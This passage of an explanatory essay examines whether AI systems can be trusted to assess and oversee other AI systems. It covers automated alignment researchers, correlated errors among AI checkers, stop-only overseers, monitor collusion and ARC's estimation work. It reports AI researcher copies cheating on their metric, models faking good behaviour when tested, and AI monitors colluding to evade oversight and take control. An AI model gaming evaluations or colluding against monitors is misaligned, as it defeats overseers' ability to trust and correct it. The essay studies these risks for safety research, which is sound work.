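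Bowkis and colleagues describe a process in which people and copies of one model, Agent *N*, estimate the probability that Agent *N*+1 is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, developers have Agent *N*+1 assess Agent *N*+2. Bowkis and colleagues explain that experiments may not be enough to make this estimate, because developers can't just give a possibly dangerous model real power and see what it does. Developers have to use indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or measurements of the model's internal activity, and decide how much weight to give each piece.

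These pieces of evidence can also share a flaw. Suppose that ten studies each have a one-in-ten chance of missing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave and would fail if it were wrong, a 5% chance that it is wrong means at least a 5% chance that they all miss the scheming. Studies by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, and there may be too many studies for anyone to trace which assumptions they share. So *v* can be low for each study but very high for the conclusion people draw from all of them.

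An AI doing research may also make mistakes that no human reviewer would look for. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an AI names a scheming test "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Other sciences recover from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Physicists once widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, but abandoned the idea after experiments and a better theory. But if an assessment of an AI is wrong, people may find out only after they have released the AI.

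### AI researchers at work

Two studies from 2026 tested AI on alignment research with measurable results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the earlier one, from April. A weak model teaches a stronger one, as a stand-in for people who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The strong model's score for learning from imperfect teaching is

(strong model's result − teacher's result) / (best possible result − teacher's result).

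The best possible result is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five days at a cost of about $18,000, reached 0.97. The copies had developed their best method on judgements about chat replies, and it scored 0.94 when the researchers applied it to mathematics and 0.47 on code. Their second-best method made the results on code worse.

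In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4. They report a gain of half a point, which could have been chance. They tried only one simple way of adapting the method, so a better attempt might work. They also think the AI researchers tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

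Some of the copies cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. Limiting how often the copies could submit results prevented cheating only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. The researchers had deliberately chosen a problem with a single numerical score so that results would be easy to check, but they still had to read how the copies had got them.

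The later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), set Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. It scored each method by how much it closed the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one. A method had to improve results on every one of several tests to get any credit. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for flattery, and 96%, for exploiting flaws in a goal. They also worked on a test that Claude had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

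For deception, the AI's methods closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced human researchers closed 20%. This comparison favors the AI, because it uses the best of more than 150 AI attempts in each run but the average of the human proposals, which the researchers couldn't revise. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* also compares the best AI method with the best human one. The AI's method did 20% better, which is still impressive for a system that costs about $4 an hour to run.

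In the experiment closest to Leike's plan, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, it found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So a weaker model can do useful work on a stronger one. But people had already chosen what to measure, and the figures cover only those ten kinds of behaviour. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

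The study also relied on a trusted component, another copy of Opus 4.8, which read each method's code before it ran and rejected any that broke the rules. Opus 4.8 later searched 1,601 records of the research and found cheating in 2.4% of them. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because this model tends to reveal its bad intentions in its written reasoning, though a later model might not. The human researchers also kept the unseen test where the AI researchers couldn't reach it, so they weren't relying on the monitor alone.

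Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because they are safer to automate than work that people can't easily judge, such as scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge. Those harder problems are the ones people most want the assistant to solve. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even when models do well on companies' alignment tests, it is hard to know whether training has made them safer or just taught them to do well on the tests. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control.

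### How much of the work AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from below 1% in February. The estimate covers all AI research and development at the company, not just alignment research, and people still supervised the work. The estimate also depends on AI judgement, because Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models.

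Claude's judgement about research also seems to be improving. Anthropic compared the next steps Claude chose at difficult points in real projects with those a human researcher chose. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, mainly by helping human researchers. AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

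Wentworth thought that doubling the speed would probably not be enough, and here the doubling applies to making models more capable. If alignment research speeds up less, the same assistance leaves it further behind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says "We are not there yet" about an AI that designs its own successor without people. According to The Decoder, the company has also warned that rare cases of misalignment could compound if AI systems come to build each other.

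Outside reviewers have examined how safe the present models are. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. An earlier METR review considered whether misalignment might lead the models to cause catastrophic harm (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*), but it was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report.

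Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that this risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A model too weak to do much harm can still be a useful assistant, especially for research that people can test. But its weakness is no reason to trust its successor, which developers are building to be more capable.

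## Safety from several imperfect parts

Developers who can't fully trust any of their models might still use several, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. The redundancy argument assumes that people already trust one part with the hardest step, so it doesn't directly apply here. Engineers call this approach defence in depth, and they value redundancy because a second brake can work when the first fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* notes that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind also appeals to it.

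### The arithmetic of three checks

Suppose the factory's owners have three AI checkers, each of which misses 10% of fatal flaws, and they build only if all three approve. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three overlook a given flaw is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so the group misses far fewer flaws than any one checker.

Now suppose that 5% of fatal flaws involve reactions that no textbook mentions, and that all three checkers learned their chemistry from textbooks. They will all miss those flaws. If *s* is the share of flaws that defeat every checker for a common reason, and *r* is each checker's miss rate on the remaining flaws, the chance that all three miss a flaw is

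*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*<sup>3</sup>.

Each checker still misses 10% of flaws overall, so 0.05 + 0.95*r* = 0.10 and *r* is about 0.053. The three together miss about 5% of flaws, fifty times as many as independent checkers would.

| Number of checkers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.00% |

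Going from three similar checkers to ten catches almost no additional flaws. But adding one checker that also misses 10% of flaws, for reasons unrelated to the others' blind spot, would cut the share of flaws that every checker misses from 5% to 0.5%. Extra checkers also lead to more good designs being rejected, because any one checker can reject a design. If each wrongly rejects 5% of sound designs, three independent checkers will together reject about 14%.

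Under this scheme, the owners don't have to trust any one checker, but they need evidence that the checkers fail in different cases. Engineers have been looking for this kind of evidence since long before AI checkers existed.

### Programs that fail together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the majority output. The combined system should be highly reliable if the versions fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They ran every program on the same million test cases.

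Most of the programs were very good, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some students had forgotten that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with the angle between them either 0 or 180 degrees. Programs from different universities often failed together because the students had found the same parts of the problem hard, not because they had copied from each other.

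In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages and kept the 48 programs that passed an initial test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with an expected 115. Using different languages didn't solve the problem, since in more than half of the cross-language pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same cases.

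Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times. But one very bad program was responsible for more than half of all the individual failures, and any two good programs could outvote it. As in the arithmetic above, voting removed separate errors but left the mistakes that many programs shared. For example, many programs checked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by calculating the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary. If two members of a group made this mistake, the group made it too, and the worst groups failed 419 times.

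### How many mistakes AI models share

AI models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so there is reason to expect shared blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to over 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

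*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that AI judges are too generous to models that resemble them. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger model from Meta as 67% correct, although the larger one was clearly better on a test with known answers. This is a problem for defence in depth, because the checkers' blind spots may overlap most when the systems they check are most capable.

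Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what such overlap does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes that would be worth as much is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to about 2.2. Adding more similar judges could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of the questions, compared with less than 0.1% if their errors had been independent. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, and deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be reasonable readings.

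Mathematics problems have less disputable answers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. But the correlations between pairs of models predicted only a little over 2%, which suggests that all the models fail on some problems for a common reason. The 5% in the factory example is therefore plausible, although neither study tested whether models notice dangerous behaviour.

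Chen also proves that measurements on pairs can't determine how often a whole group will fail. Suppose we test three checkers on 1,000 flaws. Each misses 100, and each pair has 10 misses in common, as we would expect if they were independent. The three pairs might share the same 10 flaws, in which case 1% of flaws get past all three checkers, or three separate sets of 10, in which case none do.

The obvious remedy is to choose checkers from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with 15 models from five families. If two models accept a false claim with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept it with probability

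*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. For two checkers that each miss 10% of flaws, this would reduce their shared misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each checker's error rate, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce them to 2.0%. In the experiment, mixing families made even less difference. Shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' internal activations, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

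Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether one number is smaller than another and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The factory's owners could ask each checker whether the mixture is stable on hot days and, separately, whether it is unstable. This would expose checkers that contradict themselves, but not checkers that had consistently learned the same wrong chemistry.

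Testing the whole group directly is the safest approach, but it becomes impractical when failures must be extremely rare. To be 95% confident that a group of checkers fails less than once in a billion cases, the owners would need about three billion cases without a failure. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures at this level of reliability, and that the other arguments for independence are also too weak.

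### Parts that differ in kind

In one arrangement, engineers can multiply the probabilities after all. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has two channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody claims that it is free of faults. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, prove that

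Pr(both fail when needed) ≤ *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>,

where *p*<sub>A</sub> is the chance that the complicated channel fails when the reactor needs it, and *p*<sub>B</sub> is the chance that the simple channel contains any dangerous design fault. If the first is one in 1,000 and the second is one in 100, the chance that both fail is at most one in 100,000.

Two complicated programs tend to fail together because a hard case makes both of them more likely to fail. But whether the simple channel contains a fault doesn't depend on how hard the case is, and if it contains none, it never fails. The proof assumes the two probabilities are known, but in practice people have to estimate them. It also leaves out hardware breakdowns.

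The factory could use this arrangement for its reactor, with a complicated AI monitor and a plain switch that cuts the heat at a fixed temperature. It's harder to see what could replace the switch when the danger is a flaw in a design or misleading research. A second AI checker doesn't qualify, because nobody can claim that a large neural network is probably free of faults.

If no part is nearly perfect, developers can still look for methods that fail under different conditions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* compares seven alignment methods against seven such conditions, including sudden jumps in capability, models that learn early in training to fake good behaviour, and collusion. RLHF and two close relatives, in which an AI or a weaker teacher replaces the human raters, are vulnerable to nearly all the same conditions. Debate and representation engineering, which finds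 and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, are a better combination because together they cover almost all seven conditions.

The paper calls this analysis exploratory, and its details support a more modest conclusion, because in almost every condition only one of the two methods is expected to keep working. Using both protects against more kinds of problem, but usually provides only one layer of defence against any particular kind. Both methods are also vulnerable if a model learns the wrong lesson from its training and behaves differently outside it.

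### Overseers that can only stop things

So far, the worst an extra part could do was miss a flaw or reject a good design, but some extra parts can do more damage. Suppose each guard at a nuclear site has a one-in-1,000 chance of secretly working for thieves. With 100 guards, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one does. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* argues that more security forces may produce less nuclear security, contrary to the experts who called for more guards after the attacks of September 2001.

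One reader of Wentworth's essay against using AI to oversee AI answered this worry by proposing an overseer that can only send a signal to stop the other system, which a simple machine would carry out. Such an overseer can't seize power after stopping its target, because it has no other way to act. If it fails to notice a problem, people are no worse off than they would have been without it, and if it succeeds, they have a chance to find out what went wrong.

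This seems right about the overseer's own powers, since a faulty overseer can only fail to send a stop signal or interrupt work that was going well. Interruptions aren't always harmless, though. Suddenly stopping the factory's control system during a reaction could cause the accident the overseer was there to prevent. As with a simple backup controller, the system needs a safe state to stop in.

The same reader admitted two less direct dangers. The first is that people may overestimate the protection and take bigger risks. Suppose a company would let an AI agent do 100 dangerous jobs a year without an overseer. It installs one that prevents half of all disasters, feels reassured, and lets the agent do 300 jobs. The expected number of disasters rises by 50%. This overseer makes the company safer only if the number of dangerous jobs less than doubles.

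The other danger is that developers will retrain the system whenever the overseer stops it, and so teach it to look safe. They could keep the overseer's verdicts out of training and investigate each stop by hand, but that is slow, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to make whatever change prevents further stops. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from If Anyone Builds It, raises the same problem by asking what people would do after they caught an AI cheating.

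Wentworth answered that more safeguards reduce risk only if none of them makes failure more likely. He also expected AI overseers to fail together. If a system began to think in a new way, detectors built around its old way of thinking could all stop working at once, even if it wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The measurements of shared errors give this some support. The reader had pointed to data storage, where engineers get reliable results from unreliable disks. The reply was that engineers have an exact theory of how to detect and correct errors in stored data, and nobody has a comparable theory for AI.

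I would still expect a stop-only overseer to be worth having where stopping is safe and the company doesn't relax its other precautions.

### When the parts cooperate

Yudkowsky and Soares are more worried about parts that fail together on purpose than about parts that share blind spots by accident. On their website, If Anyone Builds It, they compare the situation to a city of sociopaths that a few children are supposed to govern. The sociopaths begin in rival factions, and the children offer treasure to anyone who reports a plot. This works only until the sociopaths can take the treasure for themselves.

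They expect AI systems that are "smart enough to matter" to collude, and think the temptation would be greatest in alignment research, because an aligned superintelligence would permanently end misaligned systems' chance to take control. Systems that had worked against each other for small rewards would therefore have a strong reason to stop.

Collusion would make the earlier arithmetic useless. It assumed that the common cause *s* was a fixed 5%, which the owners could try to estimate from past cases. If the checkers can choose when to collude, *s* might be close to zero in every test and close to 100% on the one occasion that matters. Adding more checkers of the same kind would not help.

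Yudkowsky and Soares also think that extra AI systems mostly complicate a plan enough to hide where it fails. They ask whether the monitors are both clever enough to understand every trick and "dumb enough that we don't need to worry" about betrayal. In other words, they ask whether *v* is below *c* for the monitors. Combining several parts avoids this problem only when their weaknesses differ.

The rule that adding AI systems is unlikely to help if one won't do good work is too strong for ordinary mistakes. Groups of three programs failed about a third as often as single programs, even though their errors were correlated. But those programs had no goals, and the objection to adding systems is much stronger when the systems have goals, can recognise each other's intentions and can rely on each other to keep a bargain. Developers could try to make each of these conditions less likely, for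 example by using monitors too simple to plan, though simple monitors may also miss more.

### Pieces that cannot conspire

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) are trying to rule out collusion by dividing the analysis of a model into pieces that can't combine to mislead anyone, rather than by surrounding the model with other AI systems. One of them describes the plan in a post that gives a personal view of ARC's work.

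Each piece has to be simple and independent of the others. The researcher begins with a version that fails because it checks only for simplicity, examining a network's neurons one at a time. Each neuron is too simple to deceive anybody, but the network could still deceive, because deception would come from how the neurons interact. Similarly, honest assistants can together carry out a plan that none of them understands.

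ARC's example comes from number theory. Suppose we want to know what fraction of the whole numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup> (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. We check 1,000 numbers and find that 540 do. An ordinary pollster would estimate 54% for the whole range, assuming the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones.

ARC's method starts by assuming that about half of all numbers have an even number of prime factors, and that learning about one number reveals nothing about another. Checking 1,000 numbers therefore changes the estimate only for those numbers. Among them, 80 more have an even number of prime factors than an odd number, which raises the estimate for the full billion above 50% by about four millionths of a percentage point.

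That estimate would be badly wrong only if many millions of unchecked numbers were skewed in the same direction. ARC's working principle is that this doesn't happen by coincidence. If it did happen, there would be a structural reason that someone could point out and use to improve the estimate.

The same reasoning applies to a model that behaves perfectly in every test but terribly in some rare situation. Anyone who judged the model by sampling its behavior, as a pollster samples voters, would conclude that it is safe. ARC wants to use the model's internal numbers to estimate how often it would do something catastrophic, without having seen it do so, and then train the model to lower that estimate. The estimate would be a sum of simple terms with no known connection between them, so no term could offset another.

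This has worked for some simple networks with random settings. The method tracks statistical properties of the inputs, such as their average and spread, from one layer to the next. On average, it predicts the network's mean output more efficiently than running the network on many random inputs.

Training gives a useful model structure that random settings lack, and some of that structure could make the model dangerous. It might be impossible to find in the finished network, since most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond what it does. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each new structure as it forms.

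If the whole plan worked, the owners would have an estimate they could trust without trusting any AI system to make it. The estimator couldn't design a factory, so the designer would still be needed, but a second AI overseer might have little left to do, as Wentworth expected with good interpretability tools. The plan is a long way from working. ARC still needs a way to handle realistic inputs and a precise definition of the behaviour it wants to reward. It also has yet to find a non-trivial example of learned structure that it fully understands, and the researcher writes that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".
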